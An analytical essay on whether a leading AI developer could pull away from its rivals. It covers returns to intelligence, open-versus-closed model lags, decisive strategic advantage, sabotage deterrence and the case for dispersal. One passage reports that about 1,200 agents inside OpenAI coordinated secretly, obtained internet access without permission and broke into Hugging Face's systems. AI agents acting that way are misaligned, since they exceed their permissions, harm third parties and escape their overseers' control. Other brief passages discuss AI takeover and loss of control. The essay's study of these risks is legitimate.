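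This weakens the chimpanzee argument as evidence that a single brilliant AI could dominate, but it is less reassuring about a large population of AIs. They begin with much of human culture already in their training data. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads about two million tokens a year. At that rate, reading the trillion tokens they expected future AIs to train on would take half a million years. If accumulated knowledge is the main source of power, millions of copies that share every discovery could matter more than any improvement in a single model.

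### On which scale do returns diminish?

Whether returns diminish also depends on how we measure intelligence, as Ord shows with chess. Chess programs have improved fairly steadily in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. If we ignore draws, the player's chance of winning levels off as it approaches 100%, so by that measure returns eventually diminish.

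| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The first 400 points add about 41 percentage points to the chance of winning, the next 400 add 8, and the last 400 add less than one. Either "diminishing returns" or "increasing returns" could describe this table.

The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion, compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. He sees intelligence as a conversion ratio with a best possible value, so a system already close to that value can improve only slightly. But a small gain near the maximum can have large effects. If a task requires 500 correct steps in a row, an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task less than 1% of the time. Raising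 its accuracy on each step to 99.9% raises its completion rate to about 61%.

There is no agreed scale for general intelligence, so the claim that its returns diminish means little on its own. Claims about particular limits are more useful because they hold on any scale. For example, an experiment that takes five years to run will take that long however we score the intelligence of the AI that designed it. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could lose an unbalanced game. A perfect chess player with only a king, for instance, would lose to a competent opponent with a full set of pieces.

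### Mathematics and the laboratory in 2026

In 2013, Yudkowsky described progress in mathematics as limited only by the speed of thought, and progress in particle physics as limited by instruments. As of 2026, AI has made far more progress in mathematics than in fields that depend on experiments. Nathan DeBardeleben explains in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) that in mathematics an AI can propose an idea, test it and learn from the result entirely on a computer.

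OpenAI's models have disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 of the company's AI agents also found a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down under a smooth outside force. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model wrote after being given about 4,000 open problems. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

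There has been a similar burst of progress on a problem about networks. Mathematicians keep a table of the largest known networks in which each point has a limited number of links and any point can reach any other in a limited number of steps. Between the start of 2026 and 7 October, contributors replaced 192 records across 80 of the table's 126 categories. DeBardeleben cautions that earlier records are incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI was responsible.

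Even in mathematics, people now have to review and absorb results faster than they are used to, and a theorem doesn't necessarily give its discoverer any power. High returns to intelligence in mathematics are therefore weak evidence about whether the owner of the best AI could dominate its rivals.

In laboratory science, an AI may take seconds to produce an explanation that takes weeks to test. *Scaling Science* (2026) gives the example of programs that predict protein structure. They still predict the flexible parts of antibodies poorly, so designs that pass their checks can fail in the laboratory. DeBardeleben describes an experiment in which a system linked scientific concepts for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts were no longer getting further from its starting point, and a physical test might have been more useful than another round.

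More capable AI should also be better at choosing which experiments to run. DeBardeleben accepts this but points out that no amount of reasoning can supply a measurement that nobody has made.

Greater intelligence could shorten some drug trials, but not all of them. Amodei blames much of their length on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need large studies to distinguish its effect from chance. As a rule, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients. If AI designed much better drugs, smaller trials would be enough. Drugs that work well can also be approved quickly, as the mRNA vaccines against COVID were, in nine months. But a trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however quickly AI designed the drug. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that more intelligence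 can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

The need for practical laboratory skill is another obstacle. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks, which suggests that good written advice doesn't easily replace experience at the bench. But the models dated from mid-2025, and the trial didn't test what AI could do with skilled staff or robots. It also compared AI help with no AI help, so it doesn't show how much a more capable model would add.

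### Narrow and broad capability

AI may achieve little in a field because experiments there are slow, or because the AI is not very good at the work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. In the narrow acceleration they describe, algorithms improve ever faster but broad capability lags behind.

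This would happen if each improvement in algorithms added less to broad capability than the last. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises broad capability by 10%, the second by 5%, the third by 2.5%, and so on. Efficiency could keep doubling at an accelerating pace, but broad capability would never rise by more than about 21% in total. Cunningham and colleagues find this pattern plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. AI might therefore surpass people at improving algorithms but not at other practical work.

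They admit that dividing capability into two kinds is a strong simplification. AI might instead improve at an accelerating rate in everything that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and remain weaker elsewhere. Progress in these areas could eventually spread to others. Low economic output alone wouldn't show whether AI lacked broad capability or had it but was held up by experiments, permits or a lack of customers.

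A developer that wanted to dominate others would need only a large advantage in some field that brings power, not broad capability. Hacking is a plausible example because, like mathematics, it happens largely inside computers. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, and repairing them became the bottleneck. Slow human work delays a new medicine, but slow repairs could help an attacker, who can exploit a flaw until someone fixes it. Barak and Edelman hope that AI will also help people write provably secure software.

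Human rules also restrain some users of AI more than others. Amodei includes them among the limits he lists because he assumes an AI that would not break the law or harm people. These rules would do much less to slow an AI or owner willing to do both.

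## Would the leading developer pull away from its rivals?

The owner of the most capable AI could dominate the world only if every rival was too far behind to stop it. A follower's lag is the number of months by which it trails the leading developer. Even if the lag stays the same, the follower can fall further behind in capability, because AI may improve much more in four months of one year than in four months of another. The advantage a lag gives the leader therefore depends on how fast AI improves, whether that improvement accelerates, and how much extra intelligence achieves.

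### What a four-month lag is worth

In a hypothetical example, a follower reaches each level of capability exactly four months after the leader. The leader's advantage is its capability divided by the follower's. How this advantage changes depends on the growth exponent p in the equation dA/dt = kA^p, where A now stands for capability.

If p is 1/2, growth is slower than exponential, and capability rises with the square of the time since development began. After 24 months the leader has 24², or 576, units of capability and the follower has 20², or 400, so the leader's advantage is a factor of 1.44. After 120 months it is only 1.07. The gap has grown from 176 units to 944, but it is now small compared with either developer's capability.

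If capability grows tenfold every year, roughly the recent pace of METR's time horizons, a leader four months ahead of its rivals is always about 2.15 times as capable as they are. That is the cube root of ten, since four months is a third of a year.

If p is 2, the equation makes capability infinite on a particular date, and capability is inversely proportional to the time left until that date. When the leader has twelve months left, a follower four months behind has sixteen, so the leader's advantage is 16/12, or 1.33. When the leader has one month left, the follower has five, and the advantage is 5. Real growth would stop following the equation before the final date, but the leader would keep pulling away until it did.

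A lead can also become very large if growth is exponential but much faster than today. If progress ran at ten times the pace in the second example, capability would grow tenfold about every five weeks. With the same four-month lag, the leader's AI would then be about 2,150 times as capable as its rival's.

An advantage in capability brings much less power if the returns to intelligence diminish. Suppose power grows as capability raised to an exponent of 0.3, so that ten times the capability gives about twice the power. The leader with 2,150 times the follower's capability then has ten times its power.

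| Growth | Moment | Advantage in capability | Advantage in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1/2 | Month 24 | 1.44 | 1.12 |
| p = 1/2 | Month 120 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Tenfold a year | Any | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| p = 2 | A year before the limit | 1.33 | 1.09 |
| p = 2 | A month before the limit | 5 | 1.62 |
| Ten times the pace of tenfold a year | Any | About 2,150 | 10 |

If both developers reach the same ceiling, as they might on the plateau that Ord expects, the leader's advantage disappears when the follower arrives four months later. However large the lead was, it would matter in the long run only if the leader used those months to do something lasting.

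These ratios depend on the scale used to measure capability, but a follower that reaches every stage four months after the leader is four months behind on any scale.

The illustration also assumes that the lag stays at four months when progress speeds up. Suppose both developers are growing tenfold a year when the leader's AI takes over its research and makes progress ten times faster, and the follower's AI does the same four months later. The leader's advantage grows from 2.15 times to 12 times after one month, 68 times after two and about 2,150 times after four. But if the follower also learned to match each advance ten times sooner, its lag would shrink to twelve days and the advantage would return to 2.15 times. Whether the leader pulls away therefore depends largely on what determines the lag.

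### How far behind are the rivals?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, whose owners keep the weights private. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. To estimate the lag, Epoch AI took the strongest open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It used a lenient test, recalculating the scores many times from random samples of the results and counting an open model as caught up if it was ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

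The true lag may well be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers train harder for the public tests. Epoch AI also can't score models that companies haven't released. The lag also varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven months for a test in which models interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

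Many of the best open models are Chinese. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the lag has ranged from four to fourteen months.

Researchers disagree about whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. It took eight and a half months to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but less than five to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of AI agents. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. But Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the gap was getting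 wider.

Both findings could be right, because followers might copy each breakthrough sooner while the leaders move on faster. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, the open model that overtook Opus 4.5, on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7, which scored 156.2, four days before Kimi K2.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2, three days after it. How far followers are behind the newest model matters more for the balance of power than how long they take to match an old one.

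The leading companies are much closer together. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic as "too close to call". OpenAI had led for about three years, but by early 2026 most insiders agreed that Anthropic had moved ahead in the areas that mattered.

Two recent results also suggest that these companies are close. On 23 November 2026 both companies published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. It shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

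OpenAI's proof came about four hours after Anthropic's, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Zhang, 2026). The proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. They also give different lower bounds on the number of operations. For an n-by-n grid, Anthropic's bound grows roughly as exp((log n)^(4/3)) and OpenAI's as exp((log n)^(5/4)), so Anthropic's is somewhat stronger (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Either OpenAI already had its proof when Anthropic published, or its models found one within hours, so it was barely behind on this problem.

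The other result comes from a joint statement on 5 December, in which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, so one company could have been well ahead of the other.

Two coincidences are limited evidence about overall capability. Near-ties are also easier to notice than leads, because a result that only one company's models could reach would look like an ordinary success for that company. But if the closest rival is only about a month behind, the leader's advantage is a factor of 1.21 at tenfold growth a year, and 6.8 if growth is ten times as fast. The leader can be much further ahead of its other rivals.

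### How capability spreads

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with few chips might keep up with richer ones. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. To make up for such a difference, a poorer company needs ways of using chips more efficiently that help it more than they help the leader, because a technique that helps both equally leaves the leader with the same relative advantage.

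Ideas spread quickly, even when the inventor publishes little. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Just learning that something is possible can help rivals, because they then know the effort is worthwhile.

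But the leader can copy followers too, particularly if they publish their models. A follower that understood a new technique on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently still have to do most of the research themselves, even if they copy.

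In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the gap between open and closed models would widen greatly, because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances. The essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* quotes the prediction and objects that it was not coming true. In 2026 open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, which supports the objection. Published research must be only one of several ways followers learn.

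People also carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Some researchers leave the richest companies for poorer ones, but many move the other way. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese company DeepSeek, even after allowing for differences in prices. Staff movement may therefore preserve the leaders' advantage as much as it reduces it.

Epoch AI thinks distillation helps followers most. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. This can require surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its use of Claude. The gains are hard to measure, but Epoch AI guesses that distillation has the same effect as multiplying a follower's computing power several times, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing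 it.

The copies are also imperfect. On a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%. A distilled version with nearly as many parameters in use at one time scored 62.1%, and one with about a twenty-fifth as many scored 33.8%. Distilled models may do well on familiar tests but less well elsewhere. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually also has to learn from its own trial and error, and the follower needs its own chips and training tasks for that.

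A rival could catch up immediately by stealing the leader's model weights. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Most observers put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take more than a few months of quick fixes. Rivals could also catch up if the leader released its weights openly, but companies change their minds about doing this. Meta argued strongly for openness in 2024 and was leaning towards closed models two years later.

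Someone who steals or downloads a model still needs enough chips to run many copies of it and improve on it. Epoch AI expects that the gap between the United States and China won't narrow much in the next two or three years, because of American export controls and China's difficulties in making advanced chips. Smuggling chips or renting them abroad could help China, and the longer-term outlook is less certain.

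Chips also matter for self-improvement, because a company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many AI researchers of the same quality. This hardly affects the lag as long as AI contributes little to research. Once AI does most of the research, the company with more chips may improve faster even if the ratio of chips stays the same, so the follower's lag would no longer be constant.

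### If the leader keeps its best models to itself

A follower can distil only from a model it can use. If the leader used its best models only internally, followers couldn't distil from them and would find out later what is possible.

| What helps the follower | Effect if the leader keeps its best models private |
|---|---|
| Published ideas | Ends, for the methods behind those models |
| Seeing what a new model can do | Waits until release |
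| Distillation | Limited to older models |
| Open weights | Limited to older models |
| Staff changing jobs | Continues, though fewer people may know the details |
| Theft | Continues, though thieves may not know what exists |
| More chips | Continues |

Companies would have a strong reason to hold back new models during an intelligence explosion. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander discusses a scenario he helped write with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others. The team expected few new releases during the explosion, because companies would rather use their resources to speed it up. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that companies first use systems capable of AI research internally, so AI could take over much of that research without outsiders noticing.

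Developers already wait some time between training a model and releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues report a gap of 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. If Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, it released the related Fable model to the public 114 days later. With a delay of that length, a follower that needs four months after a release to catch up is nearly eight months behind the leader's unreleased model. At tenfold growth a year, an eight-month lead gives an advantage of 4.6, compared with 2.15 for a four-month lead. The difference is smaller if the follower also has a better model that it hasn't released.

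A leader that withholds its best model earns nothing from selling access to it, and it needs that money to buy chips. It could afford to do this more easily for a few months than for several years, so withholding is more feasible in a fast intelligence explosion than in a slow one.

Companies may also have good reasons for secrecy unrelated to competition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the two companies will not publish the methods behind their cryptographic findings. Attackers could use the methods before organisations replace the vulnerable systems. But each company found weaknesses without the other's help, so one company's secrecy would not have stopped the other. Secrecy most harms followers that rely on imitation. It might leave two or three companies far ahead of the rest of the world without letting any one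 of them pull away from the others.

### One system or many agents?

James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, writing in *Science* in 2026, picture an explosion of intelligence among many interacting agents, more like the growth of a society than of one mind. Good's account of an intelligence explosion, by contrast, makes it easy to imagine one system racing ahead alone.

Their picture fits the way AI companies now work, with large numbers of agents dividing up research and checking one another's results. But a single company can own all the agents in such a group. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 agents inside OpenAI were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts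 AI models.

So the social picture makes domination less likely only if the agents depend on others outside the company. A developer might need another firm's specialised tools, data from hospitals, or ideas from a rival's researchers. In Burtsev's example, two developers each need what they learn from the other to keep accelerating. If AI progress works like that, a leader that cut itself off would slow its own progress as well as its followers'. But if a society of millions of agents in one company's data centres can supply everything the next model needs, that company has little reason to share.

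OpenAI's incident also shows that a company doesn't automatically control the group of agents it owns. It might have the most capable group in the world and still be unable to make the agents carry out its plans.

### When does a lead become decisive?

A decisive strategic advantage requires far more than being ahead. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, Bostrom defined it as a level of advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". A company could earn most of the profits in AI, or a country could have the strongest army, and still fall well short of this.

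Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a gradual takeoff could put one project far ahead of its rivals, though people often assume that this would take a sudden jump. If technology advances faster everywhere, a lead of the same number of months contains more progress. A year's lead in the 1990s might have meant slightly better computers. When AI is compressing decades of research into each year, the same lead could mean weapons that the rival does not understand. The argument requires only that the lead, measured in months, does not shrink as fast as progress accelerates.

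The AI 2027 scenario applies this reasoning to open models. Alexander assumed they were a year or two behind the leaders and that the intelligence explosion would take about as long. When the leading AI passed human level, open models would be only somewhat better than the best AI of 2025 and could not restrain the leader. The lags measured in 2026 are shorter than Alexander assumed, but the argument would still hold if the explosion were also shorter.

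In a discussion beneath the essay that quotes Aschenbrenner, a commenter, apparently Kokotajlo, wrote that a one-year lag during an intelligence explosion "means irrelevance". The essay's author was not convinced. In the scenario, an AI with early-2028 capabilities can design organisms that could destroy the biosphere. An open model would have the same abilities a year later, and the author found it hard to see why it would be harmless by then.

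The commenter replied that by then an "army of superintelligences" would be running surveillance and defences, and would probably find anyone building such a weapon. Even if a group succeeded, the superintelligences would know how to limit the damage. The commenter was not confident about this. The reply also assumes that the leader has already put its AI in charge of much of the country's security, which takes more than a technical lead.

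The exchange points to a weakness in all the ratios in the illustration. Some kinds of power don't depend on being nearly as capable as the leader. According to Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working attacks. It did this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, but that lag would not have protected people whose browsers hadn't yet received the fixes.

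Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. A country with a much smaller economy and worse computers can deter an attack if it can destroy the attacker's cities. To overcome this deterrent, a leader would have to find and disable the weapons, intercept them or persuade their owners not to use them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI might help locate missiles and submarines. But the leader would need to be very sure of finding them all, because a single surviving submarine could still do terrible damage.

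### How continuous progress changes the argument

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even the first developer to build AGI may not gain a decisive strategic advantage. They describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. If progress is continuous, there may be no level that gives its owner power over everyone below it, including those only one level down, though people who want to race for AGI seem to imagine one. A developer at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29.

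This is a strong objection to the idea of a finishing line, but it doesn't refute Kokotajlo, who also assumed gradual progress. If a new level arrives every two months, a follower with a four-month lag is two levels behind. If levels arrive ten times as fast and the lag stays the same, the follower is twenty levels behind, which is more than the gap between levels 15 and 30. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a sufficiently large lead could be decisive, so the disagreement is mostly about whether anyone could get that far ahead and stay there.

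They give several reasons to doubt that the leading developer would pull away. Adding computing power and data brings less and less improvement, while followers can learn from existing models, so catching up may be easier than leading. Rivals can also steal the leader's model weights. But better algorithms might let the leader escape those diminishing returns, and better security, possibly designed by AI, might prevent theft. They do not call any of their reasons conclusive.

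Physical production gives the follower more time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly, since military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones. A leader with an excellent design would still have to build them. During the Second World War, the American government asked Ford for a bomber factory at Willow Run, and three years later the factory was producing a bomber every hour. The AI 2027 team thought that superintelligent AI could convert industry in a similar way in one year. Alexander was sceptical, and even one year is three times as long as a four-month lead.

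The comparison is less reassuring if the leader can act without factories. Chan and colleagues mention cyberspace as a place where a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one. A leader could break into rivals' data centres, damage their training runs or steal their plans, and so make a four-month lead much longer. The illustration excludes such attacks, since the follower in it repeats the leader's path undisturbed. But defenders would also have AI, and Chan and colleagues expect defences in largely digital fields to be able to keep pace with threats.

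Rivals can also combine. If the leader has ten times the power of each follower, ten followers acting together would match it, assuming their power simply adds up. They might not cooperate, and combining different armies or AI systems is difficult. But a decisive strategic advantage has to overcome all opposition, so a large lead over the nearest rival is not enough to establish one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's last reason is that the leader might lose control of its own AI. A rapid intelligence explosion leaves less time for safety work, and a developer that can't direct its AI can't use it to dominate anyone. That risk lowers the developer's expected reward, but it doesn't keep power spread among many, because if the AI took control, as MIRI fears, one system would still dominate.

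A long-lasting lag is therefore more plausible than a decisive advantage. A decisive advantage would require very rapid progress, a lag that doesn't shrink in proportion as progress speeds up, and a way to turn capability into power before rivals catch up or retaliate. A software-driven intelligence explosion with the best models kept private could meet the first two conditions. Turning capability into power in time is most doubtful where power depends on factories or where rivals have nuclear weapons, and least doubtful in cyberspace.

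### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

Rivals who expected to lose might attack the leader first. Alexander compares them to the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons. If America was about to acquire weapons that would win every conflict, the Soviet Union could surrender in advance or try something desperate to stop the programme. Similarly, if America was on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, China might consider attacking American data centres. The leader would also be tempted to use its advantage before it disappeared. John von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s for this reason. The American government never did, although it had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until 1949, so even a very large military advantage doesn't guarantee an attempt to dominate.

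In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that the threat of sabotage could become a deterrent. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, no state would try to build superintelligence, because each would know that its rivals would disable the project. The rivals would begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and would bomb data centres only as a last resort.

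In the illustration, an attack that set the leader back four months would eliminate its lead. But much of what makes AI better, such as improved algorithms, would survive the bombing of a data centre, because people would still know it and copies would be stored elsewhere. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will also be able to train a given model with fewer machines, possibly spread over many sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect sabotage to slow progress at the frontier for a while, not to stop it permanently.

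The milder forms of attack may also stop working. Even countries at war have rarely used cyberattacks to cause severe damage to a chosen target. A well-protected AI project could use large numbers of AI agents to find and repair its own weaknesses, and better surveillance might catch human saboteurs. If missiles were the only option left, a state would have to choose between letting its rival continue and risking a nuclear war. It might also attack a data centre because it wrongly believed the next major model was being trained there.

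Deterrence works only if governments all believe that superintelligence is possible and that their rivals fear it. A government that doubts either may carry on building and be surprised by an attack. Nuclear deterrence has a similar problem. But a nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, while AI capability rises continuously, so governments might disagree about which model was too capable.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence altogether, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, and they can't say which risk is greater. Deterrence might allow more time for safety research and negotiation. It might also encourage governments to train AI to watch and outmanoeuvre hostile powers, which could make the AI more inclined to seek power for itself.

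Speed and secrecy would make sabotage harder to time. In the illustration, the leader's advantage rises from 2.15 to 68 within two months after its research accelerates. A rival would have a few weeks to notice the change, agree on a response and carry it out. If the leader was keeping its best models private, the rival might not learn of the acceleration until it was too late to interfere. If the rival acted on suspicion alone, it might attack a project that was never going to pull away.

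## If AI grows like an ordinary technology, is it a mistake to centralise it?

If AI grows slowly, a sudden takeover is unlikely, and no developer is likely to get far enough ahead to frighten its rivals into sabotage. Centralising AI would therefore do little to reduce these risks, but it would still give a single body great power over everyone else. That body could raise prices, refuse to serve its critics and block inventions that threatened its position.

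### What many developers do better

Competition has already made AI much cheaper. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4 (Korinek and Vipra, *Concentrating Intelligence*, 2024). Over the same period OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92%, and the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. A monopolist might have found the same savings but would have had less reason to pass them on to customers.

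Many developers and users are also more likely than a central planner to discover what AI is good for. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Factories gained little from electric power until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first generating station, when owners rearranged whole factories around production lines. Working out how to do this took experiments in many industries. Much of the knowledge that AI needs is similarly unwritten and scattered among organisations, so no central planner could work out the best uses in advance.

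Faults, too, often appear only once a technology is in use. The medical software company Epic built a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. If every hospital relied on one model, they would all share its mistakes. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

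Central control can also stifle a technology whose main benefits nobody has seen yet. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of encryption. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and wanted a guaranteed way to read private messages, because criminals could use encryption. It eventually gave up these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

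### How normal is "normal technology"?

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They treat inventing better AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to use them as separate steps. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself board games in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing. The argument can therefore hold even if progress in the laboratory is rapid, as long as AI's effects on society arrive slowly.

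Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open weights. In phishing, for instance, a fraudster sends emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A model can't reliably distinguish a fraudster's request for a persuasive email from a marketing department's, but an email filter can block suspicious messages whoever wrote them. The filter also keeps working if someone steals a model's weights, whereas nonproliferation may fail completely after one theft.

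They admit that some of their advice could backfire. If anyone built a superintelligent AI, releasing open models and dividing oversight among several regulators would make it harder to control. They recommend these measures cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan set out an updated position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI "transformative" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. The 2025 essay had also applied that word to electricity, so using it for AI is less of a change than it seems. Their view of recursive self-improvement has changed more. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor mentioned it briefly as a possibility and expected automation to increase gradually. Now they take it seriously enough to start a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress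 towards it. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote, which suggests that AI can't yet do open-ended research.

They still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change, but they no longer treat existing institutions as adequate. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials then delay new medicines, they want to know how to make the trials faster.

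The update weakens one part of the case for dispersal. If capabilities rise quickly while institutions change slowly, society may have decades to adapt to AI's effects on jobs but only months to prepare for its misuse.

### Would wide access help attackers more than defenders?

A hospital that wants to use AI has to train staff, change its procedures and satisfy regulators, but a criminal who wants to use AI to attack the hospital doesn't. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, so their argument about misuse depends on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, not on slow adoption.

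Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly hopeful about computer security. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders have gained from these programs because they have fuller access to their own systems and can fix the flaws they find. But the adjustment can be painful. In the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites before defences improved. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to cause similar trouble for schools, hospitals and power grids, which are often poorly protected.

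One argument against restricting access is that it gains only a few months, since open models are not far behind closed ones. How much that helps depends on how quickly defenders can act. A four-month delay is very useful to a browser company that can repair a flaw in six weeks, but it does little for a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years. Restriction therefore works best alongside investment in defence, and slow growth in AI helps only if people use the time to prepare.

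Biology may be worse for defenders. Anthropic's Dario Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also needs supplies, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. That is a good answer as long as those barriers remain hard to overcome. If AI made them easy to overcome, giving defenders the same AI would not make vaccines arrive in time.

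This is a strong reason to control particular capabilities and materials, but a much weaker reason to have only one developer, because a hostile state could train its own model and thieves could steal that developer's weights.

### Could the market produce a monopoly anyway?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, such as a town's water supply. AI has some of the same features, since training a model costs a great deal, serving another customer costs little, and one general model can serve many industries. Korinek and Vipra therefore see a growing "force towards natural monopoly" as training gets more expensive. The growth of the market works against this force, and they don't know which effect will be stronger.

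Suppose a leading model costs $1 billion to train, and customers in total pay $10 billion a year more than it costs to serve them. That margin can cover training costs for ten equal developers, each training one model a year. If training costs triple every year while the margin only doubles, the margin can support six developers after one year, four after two and one after five. If the margin also triples every year, it can always support ten.

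Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power to train leading models has roughly tripled each year. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) projects that by 2030 a leading training run will cost $18–38 billion, but reproducing the previous generation's abilities will cost only about $5 million. There might then be a monopoly at the frontier and fierce competition just behind it. The monopolist could charge a high price only for what older models couldn't do.

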